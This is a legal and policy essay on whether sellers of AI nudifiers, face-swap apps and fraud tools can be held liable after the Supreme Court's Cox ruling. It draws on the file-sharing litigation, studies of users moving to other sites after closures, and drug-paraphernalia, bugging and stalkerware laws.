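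The same month, a California court let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax had marketed it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used the studios' characters in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to do the same. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), that was enough to plead inducement. Although MiniMax is based in Shanghai, the court treated its application for an American trademark as a sufficient link to the United States. Few nudifier operators are likely to leave similar evidence.

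Both rulings came before any evidence was presented, when the judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The authors suing NVIDIA still have to prove what the scripts were for. A similar caution applies to a case against Twitter, in which a photographer said the company ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge let the claim continue because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly done nothing. This is hard to square with Thomas's opinion, which Ochoa reads to mean that even knowledge of specific infringing files is not enough for liability without some step to promote infringement.

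The case against Midjourney, a general image generator, is the most useful one for judging how far Cox protects general tools. In July 2026 Midjourney asked a federal judge to reject Disney's and Warner Bros.' contributory claims, arguing that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that Cox still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. Midjourney replied in August that the studios had identified nothing it did that clearly encouraged users to infringe. Artists suing Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model is a common base for nudifiers, have also pleaded inducement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated master chart of copyright,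 DMCA and other claims* (2026).

### Three products under the two routes

If the law treated making a sexual image of someone without consent the way it treats copying a song, the two routes to liability in Cox would determine when the seller of an AI tool was liable for a fake nude that a customer made with it.

Inducement would cover a site that advertises undressing "any woman". Its slogan is the same kind of evidence as Kalem's advertisements, and a plaintiff could add its sample pictures, its instructions and the promotions it paid affiliates to post. The other route is less certain. The site would argue that some customers undress pictures of themselves, or of partners who agreed, and Sony requires only that a product be capable of substantial lawful use. Three justices in Grokster found anecdotes about lawful use unpersuasive, so the site would probably have to show that it has more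 than a few such customers.

A careful seller would delete the slogan, call the site an adult art tool and make each customer tick a box confirming consent. That would remove the easiest evidence, but if the seller appears in court, the plaintiff can still demand its old advertisements, internal messages and records of its dealings with affiliates. The tick-box would not help much. Grokster e-mailed warnings to some users but never blocked anyone, and the warnings did not protect it.

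Under either route, the developer of a general image model would not be liable just for knowing that some people use it to make fake nudes. The model has many lawful uses, knowledge does not prove intent, and leaving out a filter is not enough by itself. A plaintiff would need evidence that the developer encouraged the abuse. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) suggests looking at product design, marketing and internal communications.

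The developer can therefore protect itself by promoting only lawful uses. Filters would be useful evidence of good faith, but a developer that spends heavily on them gets little more protection than one that spends nothing. A better effect of the rule is that a developer has less reason to avoid studying how people misuse its model, because knowledge alone no longer creates contributory liability.

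The face-swap app is the hardest case of the three. It advertises putting your face on a film poster and does not mention nudes, but a user who finds the right menu can remove the clothes from a person's image. The result depends largely on whether a court judges the whole app or only that function. The whole app has substantial lawful uses, but if the court examined the function alone, as Judge Tigar did with NVIDIA's scripts, it would look much more like a service tailored to abuse.

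A plaintiff might also prove inducement without any public advertising. The plaintiff would look for "undress" among the app's hidden search keywords, which would resemble the codes Grokster put in its website. Support staff's replies explaining the function to customers would also help, as would an internal plan to charge extra for it.

The seller could avoid most of this by not building a nude function. It could instead install a general model that will undress people on request, add no filter, and let customers learn about it from one another. A court would then have no separate component or message to examine. The plaintiff's remaining evidence would be the missing filter and revenue that grows with use. Souter thought neither was enough alone, and did not say whether the two together would be. Removing a filter that came with the model would be riskier than never adding one, because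 a plaintiff could present the removal as a deliberate step towards the abuse.

### A test based on safer designs

Courts could catch that seller by asking whether it could have built the product more safely. A 2025 proposal would replace the rule on substantial lawful use with a test adapted from product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. An AI developer could be liable if it passed up a reasonable alternative design or process that would have reduced infringement. Alternatives would include filtering user requests and model outputs, cutting off repeat offenders, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer's refusal to let outside researchers test its model might also count against it in court.

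The argument for the change is that Sony suits a product the seller no longer controls after sale, whereas an AI company can keep improving its model after release. Under the law before Cox, staying in touch with users could add to a developer's liability because the developer learned what they were doing. A developer that released a model and had no further contact with users faced less legal risk, which discouraged useful updates. The design test would reward those updates. It would also reach the face-swap seller above, because the missing filter would become the central issue.

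Cox has weakened the argument for the proposal and made its adoption less likely. A developer no longer becomes liable for contributory infringement just by learning about it, so staying in touch carries less legal risk. A lower court could hardly adopt the design test now, because the majority refused to extend liability beyond inducement and tailored services, and failing to take precautions doesn't fall into either category. Congress would have to write the test into the statute.

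Even if Congress did, the test would be hard to apply. AI changes so quickly that a filter no one had in January may be standard by June. Developers also keep much of their work secret, so a plaintiff would struggle to show what was possible at the relevant time. Sony's rule lets an inventor judge fairly reliably before launch whether a product is legally safe to sell. Under a design test, a jury in 1984 might have decided that Sony should have built a recorder that obeyed a "do not copy" signal. The cost of testing and monitoring would also fall hardest on small developers.

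The test would add least against the worst sellers, because inducement liability already covers them and their products have no safer version. In one respect it makes more sense for fake nudes than for copyright, because a filter can recognise a naked body far more easily than an unlicensed copy. A narrow statute requiring image apps to block sexual pictures of real people would therefore lead to fewer disputes about what was reasonable.

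### Where copyright stops

Most people harmed by misuse tools have no copyright claim. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. If a stranger runs a woman's selfie through a nudifier, she can sue as the copyright owner, though in the United States she generally has to register the picture first. If an ex-boyfriend took the picture, he probably owns the copyright, and he infringes nobody's copyright by running it through the nudifier. Copyright law would even treat his request as one of the site's lawful uses. Copyright doesn't help against fraud either, because it does not protect a cloned voice, and a bank that accepts a fake passport has no copyright in passports.

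Cox interprets copyright law, so it matters for most AI misuse only by analogy. A state court applying its own privacy or negligence law does not have to follow it. Judges in other fields may still borrow from it, and the Supreme Court had already taken a narrow view of aiding-and-abetting liability in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a terrorism case.

Trademark law may be more favorable to plaintiffs. Under Inwood v. Ives (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. This is close to the standard the Court rejected in Cox. A bank might use Inwood against the seller of a tool that builds fake login pages bearing the bank's logo. Ochoa expects trademark defendants to ask courts to apply the Cox rule to them too, and appeals courts to disagree about whether to do so.

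Legislatures can avoid the problem more simply by forbidding supply of the tool, as Minnesota's statute does. Thomas objected to judges extending liability beyond what Congress had written, and that objection does not apply to such a statute.

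## What the file-sharing lawsuits did to the supply of software

Record companies and film studios won every major case they brought against the makers of file-sharing programs. *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (Giblin, 2012) nevertheless argues that more such programs were available afterwards than ever before. The article draws on *Code Wars*, Giblin's history of ten years of this litigation. The lawsuits could have reduced the number of companies making the programs, the number of programs available or the amount of illegal copying. These did not rise and fall together, so the growth in programs does not by itself show that the lawsuits failed.

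### From a central server to no operator

Napster kept a central list of which user had which song, so every search passed through the company's computers. This made the service fast but also gave the company the knowledge and control that courts then looked for when deciding liability. Napster shut down after a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2001. Legal scholars described the ruling as a roadmap for later developers, who could avoid liability by keeping searches off their own computers and giving up any power to police the network.

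In 2000, two programmers at a company owned by AOL wrote the file-sharing program Gnutella in two weeks. AOL quickly withdrew it, but thousands of people had already downloaded it, and within days working source code was public. Gnutella had no central server because users' computers passed on one another's searches. Nobody could switch it off, but traffic overwhelmed the network, which once crashed for more than a month.

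FastTrack, the system behind Kazaa, ran searches on the computers of users with the fastest machines and connections, so the company needed no servers like Napster's. People downloaded Kazaa an estimated 317 million times in under four years. FastTrack's owners also licensed the system to Grokster and to StreamCast, which used it for Morpheus. When a licensing dispute locked Morpheus users out of FastTrack, StreamCast quickly built a replacement on the free Gnutella code.

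The programmer Bram Cohen wrote BitTorrent while unemployed and released it in 2002. Its design separated the software from everything a court might hold its maker responsible for. BitTorrent breaks a file into pieces, and people downloading the file send one another the pieces they already have. A small "torrent" file describes the pieces, and a computer called a tracker puts the users in touch. Other people usually run the trackers and the websites that list torrents, so the maker of the software controls neither. Later versions let users find one another without a tracker, and in 2009 the Pirate Bay, a Swedish site notorious for listing pirated films, turned off its tracker. BitTorrent gets faster as more people download the same file, although scholars had expected designs that avoided liability to be slower.

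### Companies left but programs did not

Most of the file-sharing companies left the market soon after the Supreme Court's Grokster ruling in 2005. Grokster settled that November. BearShare agreed to pay $30 million in May 2006, and the firms behind Kazaa and eDonkey settled that July and September. StreamCast kept litigating and lost in September 2006. LimeWire lasted longest, until a court order shut it down in October 2010.

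Businesses with names, offices and money to lose left the market first, roughly as the rule about sellers' profits and penalties predicts. Several settled without waiting for a judgment of their own, which suggests that the ruling also deterred companies it did not name. But it did so slowly. Giblin points out that by the time Kazaa and LimeWire closed, newer technology had overtaken them and they had already made most of their profits.

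Closing a company could also end its program if nobody else had the source code. Kazaa's owners kept FastTrack's code so secret that an Australian court doubted it had ever seen the real version. After they settled in 2006, development stopped. Late that year a German traffic-analysis firm put FastTrack's share of file-sharing in Germany at 0.06 per cent.

Where the code was public, other developers carried on. Giblin found 2,180 file-sharing projects on SourceForge, a site that hosts free software, in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008. This 61 per cent rise in fourteen months does not show that the Grokster ruling caused the growth, because both counts come from after the ruling, and Giblin acknowledges that there are no reliable figures for the number of programs from Napster onwards. The counts also give an abandoned student exercise the same weight as a program with a million users.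 BitTorrent, the most important of the new systems, came out three years before the ruling.

Giblin's explanation is more convincing than the count. Secondary liability worked for printing presses and video recorders because making them took a lot of money, and the few firms that could afford it wanted to earn the money back and keep their designs from competitors. None of this has to be true of software. In 2004 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten published a working file-sharing program fifteen lines long, and others soon wrote shorter ones, one of them six lines. Felten and the others earned nothing from these programs. A developer with no revenue has no profits for a court to take and no business plan for a plaintiff to use as evidence of intent.

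By the time Giblin wrote, nobody had sued the maker of a BitTorrent program over its users' copying. Winning such a case would have achieved little, because inducement liability depends on how a particular developer behaved, and another developer could have kept distributing an almost identical program. The industry turned instead to internet providers, a strategy that the Cox decision has since made much harder.

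### What users did when a service closed

Total use is the most important measure and the least well documented. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2008), a digital-rights group critical of the lawsuits, reported that Aimster and AudioGalaxy took over from Napster, that LimeWire, Morpheus and Kazaa followed them, and that eDonkey and BitTorrent then replaced some of those. The media-measurement company BigChampagne estimated that 9.35 million people were sharing files at any one moment in 2007, two years after Grokster.

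LimeWire's closure produced the clearest drop. According to the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker, recent versions of the program checked for updates and could shut themselves down until the user installed a new release. The company triggered that feature and never issued the release, which cut off most users. But Complete Music Update's *Did LimeWire’s demise result in an instant fall in file-sharing?* (2011) noted that the software could still be used and that an unofficial new version was circulating.

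*Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* gives the main results of the market-research firm NPD Group's surveys of music downloading. At the end of 2007, 16 per cent of American internet users downloaded music from file-sharing networks. By the third quarter of 2010 the share was 12 per cent, and in the fourth quarter, when LimeWire closed, it was 9 per cent. More than half of the fall came before the closure. But the earlier decline averaged about a third of a percentage point a quarter, so it is hard to attribute a three-point drop in one quarter to the existing trend.

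The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many former LimeWire users kept sharing files with other programs. LimeWire's share of file-sharers fell from 56 to 32 per cent, so its users dropped from about 6.7 to 2.9 per cent of everyone online, a loss of 3.8 points. File-sharing as a whole lost only 3 points, which suggests that about a fifth of the people who stopped using LimeWire still shared files with another program. Because NPD's percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent.

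Even that may be too low. SiliconANGLE (2011) objected that NPD asked only about file-sharing networks, so people who switched to YouTube or an upload site would appear to have quit. The survey covered 5,549 consumers, according to TechSpot's *Just 9% of US Internet users were P2P music pirates*. It also ended within about three months of the closure, too soon to show whether people went back.

Two later closures involved websites rather than programs, and researchers studied them more carefully. In January 2012 American authorities seized Megaupload, a site where people stored large files and shared links to them, including many links to films. Danaher and Smith (*Gone in 60 Seconds*, 2014) obtained data on weekly digital sales and rentals from three film studios in twelve countries. The share of internet users who had used Megaupload ranged from under 2 per cent in the United States to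 nearly 17 per cent in Spain. If the closure pushed people towards paying, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular.

After Megaupload closed, the studios' weekly digital sales rose by about 2.5 to 3.3 per cent more for each extra percentage point of a country's earlier Megaupload use. The closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over eighteen weeks. The researchers repeated the test on the same months a year later and found no such pattern, so the season does not explain it. The evidence is limited because it covers only twelve countries, and much of the contrast comes from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico.

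But few of Megaupload's users became customers. The site and its streaming service had about 24 million visitors in those countries in the month before the seizure. The closure brought the three studios roughly 53,000 to 66,000 extra sales and rentals a week, or about one a month for every hundred former visitors. Other studios presumably gained too. The study leaves out cinemas, DVDs and subscriptions, and it doesn't measure how many of the remaining visitors kept watching pirated films.

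Police shut down the German streaming site kino.to in June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses records of every web page visited that year by 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Hardly anyone outside the German-speaking countries used kino.to, so the other three countries show what would probably have happened without the raid. The site had received 79 per cent of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites. If none of its users had switched to other sites, their visits to such sites should have fallen by about that much, but they fell by only 27 per cent, so users replaced roughly two-thirds of what they had lost.

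Across all the Germans in the sample, visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 per cent compared with the other countries. The researchers found no overall rise in visits to cinema websites, paid video services or Amazon's DVD pages. Among those who had used kino.to and no other pirate site, however, visits to cinema websites rose by 2.6 per cent.

Publicity even brought in new users. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who read news about the raid increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named other sites or suggested viewers faced no legal risk. This group contained only 100 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

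Arrests and prison sentences did not keep newcomers out either. Police arrested kino.to's operators at once, and courts later sentenced six of them to up to four and a half years. Yet a new site, kinoX.to, opened about four weeks after the raid and soon had a third of the market. An existing rival, movie2k.to, held another third, and seventeen smaller sites shared the rest. The next raid would have had to close several sites to have the same effect. Kino.to had been earning about €150,000 a month from advertising, and the operators of its successors evidently thought similar income was worth the risk.

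By contrast, within days of Megaupload's closure, its rivals Filesonic and Fileserve stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, which made the sites useless for piracy. Many competitors followed. An international seizure backed by American prosecutors may have frightened these companies more than a German raid frightened the operators of streaming sites. Even so, Aguiar and colleagues cite research showing that new file-storage sites appeared at a faster rate after Megaupload closed.

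### Did the lawsuits help, or did Spotify and Netflix?

Giblin's account supports the view that the lawsuits failed. Free programs survived, and the companies that closed were mostly past their peak. A more favourable view is that the lawsuits removed the products that ordinary people found easiest to use and drove away investors who might have improved them. Kazaa users could search for a song inside the program, while BitTorrent users generally had to find a torrent on a website and open it in separate software. Danaher and Smith made a similar argument about Megaupload. Next TV's *Digital Movie Revenue Climbed After U.S. Shut Down Megaupload* quotes them as saying that its closure had made piracy less reliable and less convenient, and that some people were willing to pay as a result.

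On that view, the lawsuits also gave licensed services time to grow. But those services arrived during the same years and could have reduced piracy on their own. Their launch dates help separate the two effects. Spotify opened in the United States in July 2011, so it cannot explain LimeWire's collapse in autumn 2010. Digital shops such as Apple's iTunes, which had sold songs since 2003, may well explain part of the slower decline before it.

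In Germany, by contrast, a raid closed Kino.to three years before Netflix arrived, when discs still made up more than 96 per cent of the home-video market. Few lawful services were as convenient, and most of the site's users moved to other pirate sites. The lack of a good lawful alternative may explain why the raid raised so little extra revenue, and Aguiar and colleagues expect that better and cheaper licensed services would convince more people to switch.

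A comparison within the Netherlands also suggests that licensed services reduced piracy. Music piracy there fell from 35 to 23 per cent between 2008 and 2012, while video piracy rose from 11 to 18 per cent. The researchers who collected those figures attributed the difference to how people rated the price and availability of lawful music and video. Other research that Aguiar and colleagues cite found that Spotify reduced music piracy.

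The licensed services probably explain more of the lasting decline, and the closures probably explain some of the sudden falls. It is harder to judge whether the services would have grown as much without the lawsuits, because nobody can observe a music market in which Kazaa stayed in business and attracted investors. The Megaupload study shows that closing a popular site can move some customers to lawful shops, but it covers only eighteen weeks in a market where those shops were already open.

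### What carries over to nudifiers and fraud tools

No licensed service could draw users away from nudifiers the way Spotify drew listeners away from music piracy. Lawful pornography and AI-generated images of invented people might satisfy some customers, but both are already easy to find, so anyone who would settle for them has probably done so. Those who still use a nudifier want a picture of a particular classmate, colleague or celebrity who has not agreed to it, and no new product can lawfully supply that.

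Most fraud tools have no lawful substitute either. A scammer who loses a chatbot built for writing scam messages may turn to a general one, but the scam is still a crime. Fake documents are a partial exception, because some of OnlyFake's customers may only have wanted to avoid giving a cryptocurrency exchange their real passport. A more private way of proving identity might have satisfied them, but it would not have satisfied customers who wanted to open an account in someone else's name.

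Without a substitute, demand for fake nudes will not fade as demand for pirated music did, so enforcement would have to continue for as long as people want them. But success is easier in one respect. A film studio gains nothing when a pirate gives up and buys nothing, which is why the few new customers studios gained from Megaupload's closure were a modest return. When a schoolboy gives up on making a fake nude, his classmate is spared, regardless of what he does instead. Even a fall like the 27 per cent among kino.to's users would matter if it lasted.

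Hosted nudifiers have more in common with kino.to than with LimeWire. They are websites, so a customer can switch without installing anything. Kino.to's successors could open quickly because the films were stored on other companies' servers and survived the raid. The image models that nudifiers run likewise remain available after a site closes. A new nudifier also works equally well for its first customer, whereas a new file-sharing network is of little use until other people join and share files. Displacement after a single closure may therefore be closer to the two-thirds seen in Germany than to LimeWire's estimated one-fifth.

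Driving out commercial sellers could reduce the supply of nudifiers more than it reduced the supply of file-sharing programs, until customers can easily run the software themselves. File-sharing programs spread without a business behind them partly because users' own computers did the work. The operator of a hosted nudifier has to pay for the computing behind every image, including the free ones, so a hobbyist could not serve millions of visitors for long without income.

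AI tools built for misuse may also attract fewer volunteers than file-sharing did. Giblin cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that file-sharing seemed harmless to its users because friends and strangers were exchanging songs without payment. Programmers published file-sharing projects openly and built reputations on them. Someone who writes software that makes nude images of people without their consent has more reason to hide, although the hobbyists on 4chan show that approval from a small group can be enough to motivate volunteers.

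Regulators could face the same news effect as in Germany. When a prosecutor announces that a nudifier has closed, the press will cover it, and some articles may name its competitors. The evidence from kino.to is thin, but it suggests that the announcement should leave out the names of sites that are still running and stress the legal risk to users.

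## Paraphernalia laws: banning a thing for what it is designed to do

A seller can often avoid inducement liability by staying quiet about what its software is for. A paraphernalia law makes silence less useful because it bans a kind of object. Prosecutors have to show that the product fits the definition and that the seller had the required knowledge, but they don't have to find a buyer who misused it. The best-known paraphernalia laws cover drug pipes. Congress has taken much the same approach to bugging equipment and tools that break copy protection.

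### The drug paraphernalia statute

The U.S. Code's *Drug paraphernalia* section makes it a federal crime to sell paraphernalia, offer it for sale, send it through the mail or across state lines, or import or export it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and the government can seize the goods after a conviction. Owning a pipe is not a federal offence, although many states punish it.

Drug paraphernalia means any equipment, product or material "primarily intended or designed for use" in making, concealing or taking an illegal drug. The statute names fifteen examples, including bongs, cocaine freebase kits and roach clips, which hold the last part of a cannabis cigarette. Prosecutors have little need to argue about the purpose of these items. When an item's purpose is in doubt, a court can consider any relevant evidence, and the statute suggests eight factors. The same factors could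 help a court classify an image app.

| Factor in the statute | Possible evidence about an image app |
|---|---|
| Instructions supplied with the item | A help page on which photographs undress best |
| Materials that explain or depict its use | Before-and-after samples |
| Advertising | Slogans, search ads and banners supplied to affiliates |
| How the seller displays it | Hidden search keywords, or links from a pornography forum |
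| Whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of similar goods, such as a licensed tobacco dealer | Whether the company also sells ordinary photo software |
| The item's share of the seller's total sales | The nude function's share of the company's revenue |
| Lawful uses in the community | How many customers undress only themselves or people who agreed |
| Expert testimony | A researcher's account of what the app does with ordinary photographs |

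The statute exempts items "traditionally intended for use with tobacco products" that a business sells in the normal lawful way, and anyone whom federal, state or local law authorises to make or distribute paraphernalia. A state that licenses cannabis shops can therefore arguably exempt them from the federal paraphernalia ban.

### Vagueness and the seller's knowledge

A paper clip can be used as a roach clip, and a law that lets the police decide which paper clips are illegal gives shopkeepers no fair warning. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Licensed shops had to record every buyer's name and address for the police. Few shops would want the licence and few customers would sign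 the register, so the rule worked much like a ban. The Flipside, which sold records, jewellery and pipes, sued before the village had enforced it.

The justices upheld the rule. Justice Marshall wrote that "designed for use" refers to features the manufacturer gave an item, so it excludes ordinary pipes, while "marketed for use" refers to the retailer's deliberate choices about display. The Flipside had placed the magazine *High Times* and a book about the pleasures of cocaine close to its pipes and rolling papers. It also had a sign saying customers had to be 18 to buy "head supplies". A business that challenges a whole law as vague before anyone enforces it has to show that the law is unclear in every application. The Flipside could not show this because the rule plainly covered its own goods.

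The village's officials were less sure of the boundaries, and their testimony showed that they were confused about certain items and relied heavily on police officers' judgment. Marshall accepted that this created a risk of discriminatory enforcement, but he thought the marketing test was less risky because officers would not have to classify goods one by one.

In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered what a seller of drug paraphernalia must know. Lana Acty owned an Iowa shop that sold bongs, "Coke Kits" and chemicals for diluting drugs. She argued that "primarily intended" in the statute meant the seller's own intention, but Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Court read it as referring to an item's likely use. The government had to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with illegal drugs, but not that the seller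 wanted them to or knew what any one customer would do. Blackmun reasoned that sellers want to make sales and are indifferent to what happens next. If the law required a purpose, someone selling freebase kits could escape conviction by truthfully saying that they didn't care how the kits were used.

This is almost the reverse of the rule in Cox, which protected an internet provider that had received notices about particular infringing customers. The difference makes sense because the definition of paraphernalia excludes general products before anyone considers what the seller knew. An internet connection could never meet that definition. A general image model could not either, as long as most customers used it for something else, even if its developer knew that thousands of people used it to make fake nudes.

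Three justices agreed with the result but wanted intent to count as well. They thought a shopkeeper who explains how to take drugs with a razor blade or a drinking straw has sold paraphernalia. The majority replied that what matters is how customers generally use an item, so one customer's remark cannot turn a box of paper clips into contraband. But it accepted that a shop's display can make some scales or razor blades paraphernalia when identical ones sold elsewhere are not. A general image model marketed on a website with slogans about undressing women seems much like those scales.

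### Copy protection and bugging equipment

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act bans trafficking in tools that get round the technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to break the lock, if it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from breaking the lock, or if its seller markets it for that use. This is much stricter on sellers than the Betamax rule, because a few legitimate customers would not make a tool legal if almost all its sales were for breaking locks. As with DeCSS, though, a ban does not remove the copies people already have.

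A 1968 federal statute applies a similar test to bugging equipment. It punishes anyone who makes, possesses, sells or ships a device "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years. According to the Justice Department's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, Congress had in mind devices such as microphones disguised as cuff links, fountain pens or the olive in a martini. It did not mean to ban the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, even though a spy could use one.

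The same section makes it a separate crime to advertise any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception. The Justice Department notes that this applies even when the recording would be lawful because one person in the conversation agreed to it. A similar rule for AI would cover the seller of a general photo editor advertised as a way to undress classmates in photos, whatever the editor's main purpose, but not a seller who did not advertise such a use.

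### Two stalkerware convictions in twelve years

Prosecutors have used the bugging law against stalkerware, software secretly installed on another person's phone to read their messages or track their movements. The first case concerned StealthGenie, an app that recorded calls, copied emails and could turn a phone into a listening device. According to the Justice Department's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*, the app's business plan identified its target customers as people who suspected a spouse or partner of cheating. The seller, Hammad Akbar, lived in Lahore, but the app's website ran from a data centre in Virginia. On 26 September 2014 a federal judge allowed the FBI to disable the site, and Akbar was arrested in Los Angeles the next day.

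Akbar pleaded guilty that November. In a parallel civil suit, described in the Justice Department's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently*, a judge permanently banned the sale and advertising of the app. VOA reported a $500,000 fine and an order to hand over the source code. Enforcement was quick and thorough, but it depended on the American server and on Akbar's trip to California.

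The next conviction, of Bryan Fleming, came more than eleven years later. Fleming ran pcTattletale, a Michigan company that sold software for recording everything on another person's phone. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* reports that federal agents began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other sites in June 2021. An agent posing as an affiliate marketer asked Fleming for advertising material and received a banner calling the product the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to monitor a boyfriend, and Fleming offered to help. Nudifier sellers also recruit affiliates, so investigators could collect evidence against them the same way.

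Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. The sentence was supervised release and a $5,000 fine, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. At the $99.99 the agent paid, about 50 subscriptions would cover the fine. The business had already closed in 2024, after a data breach exposed more than 138,000 customers, so the breach did more than the prosecution to take the product off the market.

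These numbers imply a very weak deterrent. One conviction among roughly 100 sites over four and a half years is a chance of about 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate, even a fine as large as Akbar's would cost the average seller an expected $1,000 or so a year, and a fine like Fleming's about $10. This leaves out legal bills, the stigma of a conviction and action by the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer-protection agency), which has also pursued stalkerware companies. Including them would raise the expected cost, but probably not enough to deter a profitable seller abroad.

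Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record that the conviction would probably frighten operators in the United States, but that many others were out of reach. She also said the trade seemed to be shrinking, citing a count of products on the market that fell from 20 in 2021 to 17 in 2025. That drop came before Fleming's plea.

### "For tobacco use only"

Head shops, which sell equipment for drug users, have long labelled their pipes "for tobacco use only". The label gives them little protection under the federal statute. A court could treat it as a written instruction, which is one of the eight factors, but the shop's advertising and customers' habits can outweigh it. Congress also left sellers' statements about their own intent off the list, although the model law it worked from had included them. The tobacco exemption depends on what people have traditionally used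 an item for, so a new label does not make a bong exempt.

An importer, Contempo, tried a version of the tobacco defence in a 1989 forfeiture case (*869 F.2d 955*). It argued that the government was applying the law to pipes for ordinary tobacco and that its ceramic goods were not primarily intended for drugs. The appeals court's test, which Blackmun later quoted, was whether the defendant knew there was a strong probability that people would use the items with drugs, and a label alone could hardly settle that.

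Labels protect suppliers much better when the law depends on the supplier's stated purpose. In England, supplying an object for taking an illegal drug is a crime unless the law lists an exception. Harris, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation, respiration and drug paraphernalia policy*, explain that shops can sell glass and metal pipes as ornaments or for legal substances, but a drug clinic that hands out a safer pipe with advice on using it breaks the law. The rule therefore favours suppliers who are vague about the purpose over those who are honest about it.

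The pcTattletale website also carried a disclaimer warning customers against unlawful use, while other passages promoted the app for spying on partners. The disclaimer did not prevent the charge against Fleming, but because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to weigh it against the promotional passages. A nudifier's terms of service might require the consent of the person in the picture. Under a test like the one in the federal drug statute, that clause would count for little beside sample pictures and a slogan about undressing "any woman". But if lawmakers banned only services "intended for use without consent" and judged intent by the seller's own words, the clause could become a complete defence.

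A seller can also hide the product itself. The Justice Department's *Operation Pipe Dreams Puts 55 Illegal Drug Paraphernalia Sellers Out of Business* (2003) described pipes made to look like highlighter pens and lipsticks, which sellers marketed with code names and symbols. Disguise makes a seller harder to find, but it later gives prosecutors a good argument that the pipe was designed for drugs, since tobacco smokers have no obvious reason to want one that looks like a lipstick. The same is true of a photo app that reveals its nude-image function only after installation.

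### What happened to the pipe trade

Operation Pipe Dreams and a related investigation in Iowa are the best-known large-scale attempts to enforce the federal statute. Prosecutors charged 55 people in one day, including operators of national distributors and shopkeepers in western Pennsylvania, and the Drug Enforcement Administration announced that 11 websites had closed. As with file-sharing, the defendants were the sellers who were easiest to find, since they had registered businesses, warehouses and street addresses.

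The announcement measured success by the number of people charged and sites closed, and gave no figures for pipes sold, shops open or prices before and after. Searches of four Iowa shops produced more than $2 million in goods. The Los Angeles Times' *Paraphernalia Sites Take Hit in Fed Crackdown* quoted a prosecutor's estimate that the market might be worth $1 billion a year, which would put the seized goods at about 0.2 per cent of it. The prosecutor had a reason to make the problem sound large, but even if the market were a tenth of that size, the share would be only 2 per cent. About a year later, federal authorities were taking action against more distributors in North Carolina, the Austin Chronicle reported. The operation evidently didn't end the trade, but we can't tell whether it reduced the trade without sales or price data.

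In England, Harris and colleagues surveyed 727 people who had smoked crack cocaine in the previous month, mostly clients of drug services. Although a shop could sell them a pipe as an ornament, 69 per cent used homemade or repurposed pipes, and 52 per cent used shop-bought ones. People made pipes from umbrella handles, tin cans and the plastic cases of asthma inhalers. Users of such a simple object can easily make their own, which limits what any ban on selling it can achieve. The survey did not compare England with a place where clinics can supply pipes, so it cannot show how much the law contributed to the use of homemade pipes.

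### When the ban covers protective products

Paraphernalia laws did their clearest harm because they were so broad. Equipment "for use" with drugs includes a clean syringe as well as a bong. Vital Strategies, a public-health organisation, describes overwhelming evidence that using a new syringe for every injection prevents the spread of infections through the blood. It also cites promising research suggesting that fentanyl test strips, which show whether a drug contains that very strong opioid, lead some people to inject more safely. Paraphernalia laws have made both products illegal in many states.

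The effects have lasted for decades. The Network for Public Health Law's *Access to Safer Drug Use Supplies Has Improved* (2026) found that only 21 states allow people to possess syringes for injecting illegal drugs. Forty states permit programmes that hand out clean syringes, but seven of those do not clearly allow recipients to possess them. Iowa's definition of paraphernalia still includes drug-checking equipment, according to *Methamphetamine in the Midwestern United States*.

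Fear of the police can also keep people away from a service that is allowed to operate. *Contextual factors affecting the implementation of drug checking for harm reduction*, a review of North American research, found that legality was one of the barriers drug users mentioned most often. Visits to one American drug-checking service fell from 42 to 23 a month after a local initiative increased policing. Patrons said they feared arrest for carrying either the drugs or the testing equipment. This is only one service, and the cause was the police presence rather than a new law on test strips.

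Legislators have mostly fixed the harm done by these laws one product at a time. Britain allowed clinics to supply syringes in 1986, other injecting equipment in 2003, and foil for smoking heroin in 2014. Crack pipes remain banned there. In the United States, Maine lifted its restrictions on injecting and smoking equipment in 2021, Minnesota followed in 2023, and in 2024 New Jersey exempted products that reduce the harm of drug use.

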